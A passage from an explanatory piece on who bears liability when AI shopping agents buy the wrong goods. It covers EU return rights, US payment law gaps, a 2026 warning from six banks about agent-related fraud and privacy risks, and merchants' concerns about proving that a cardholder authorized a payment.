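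EU consumer law gives a buyer who receives the wrong shoes a simpler remedy. The Consumer Rights Directive lets people return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to establish whether the agent made a mistake. The merchant must refund the price and the cost of its cheapest standard delivery, but not the extra charge for express delivery. The buyer usually pays the return postage. The US has no general federal equivalent for online purchases.

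Neither system of payment law makes the agent's operator responsible for a bad choice of shoes. The buyer could still have a claim under the operator's terms of service, depending on what those terms exclude.

### What banks and merchants want

On September 22, 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) warned that shopping through AI agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks reported that customers worry about agents buying the wrong thing or spending too much, and don't know whom to contact if something goes wrong. The banks also warned about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer buyers toward payment methods with weaker protection.

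Banks want rules requiring companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to explain more about how agents make decisions. Disclosure would help with disputes, because a bank that knows an agent placed the order can ask for the buyer's original request. Banks also have money at stake, since they usually reimburse the cardholder first. The Consumer Bankers Association, their US trade group, argues that newer kinds of fraud have exposed gaps in the law behind Regulation E and that agents may expose more.

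Merchants worry that the bank will then pass the loss on to them. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a merchant can prove that the cardholder authorized a payment an agent started, and expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to block agents. Signed mandates could provide that proof once more merchants can check them. In Britain, The Payments Association subtitled its survey of online retailers "An unresolved liability question". It says the Mills Review at the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, will need to address the main barrier merchants face.
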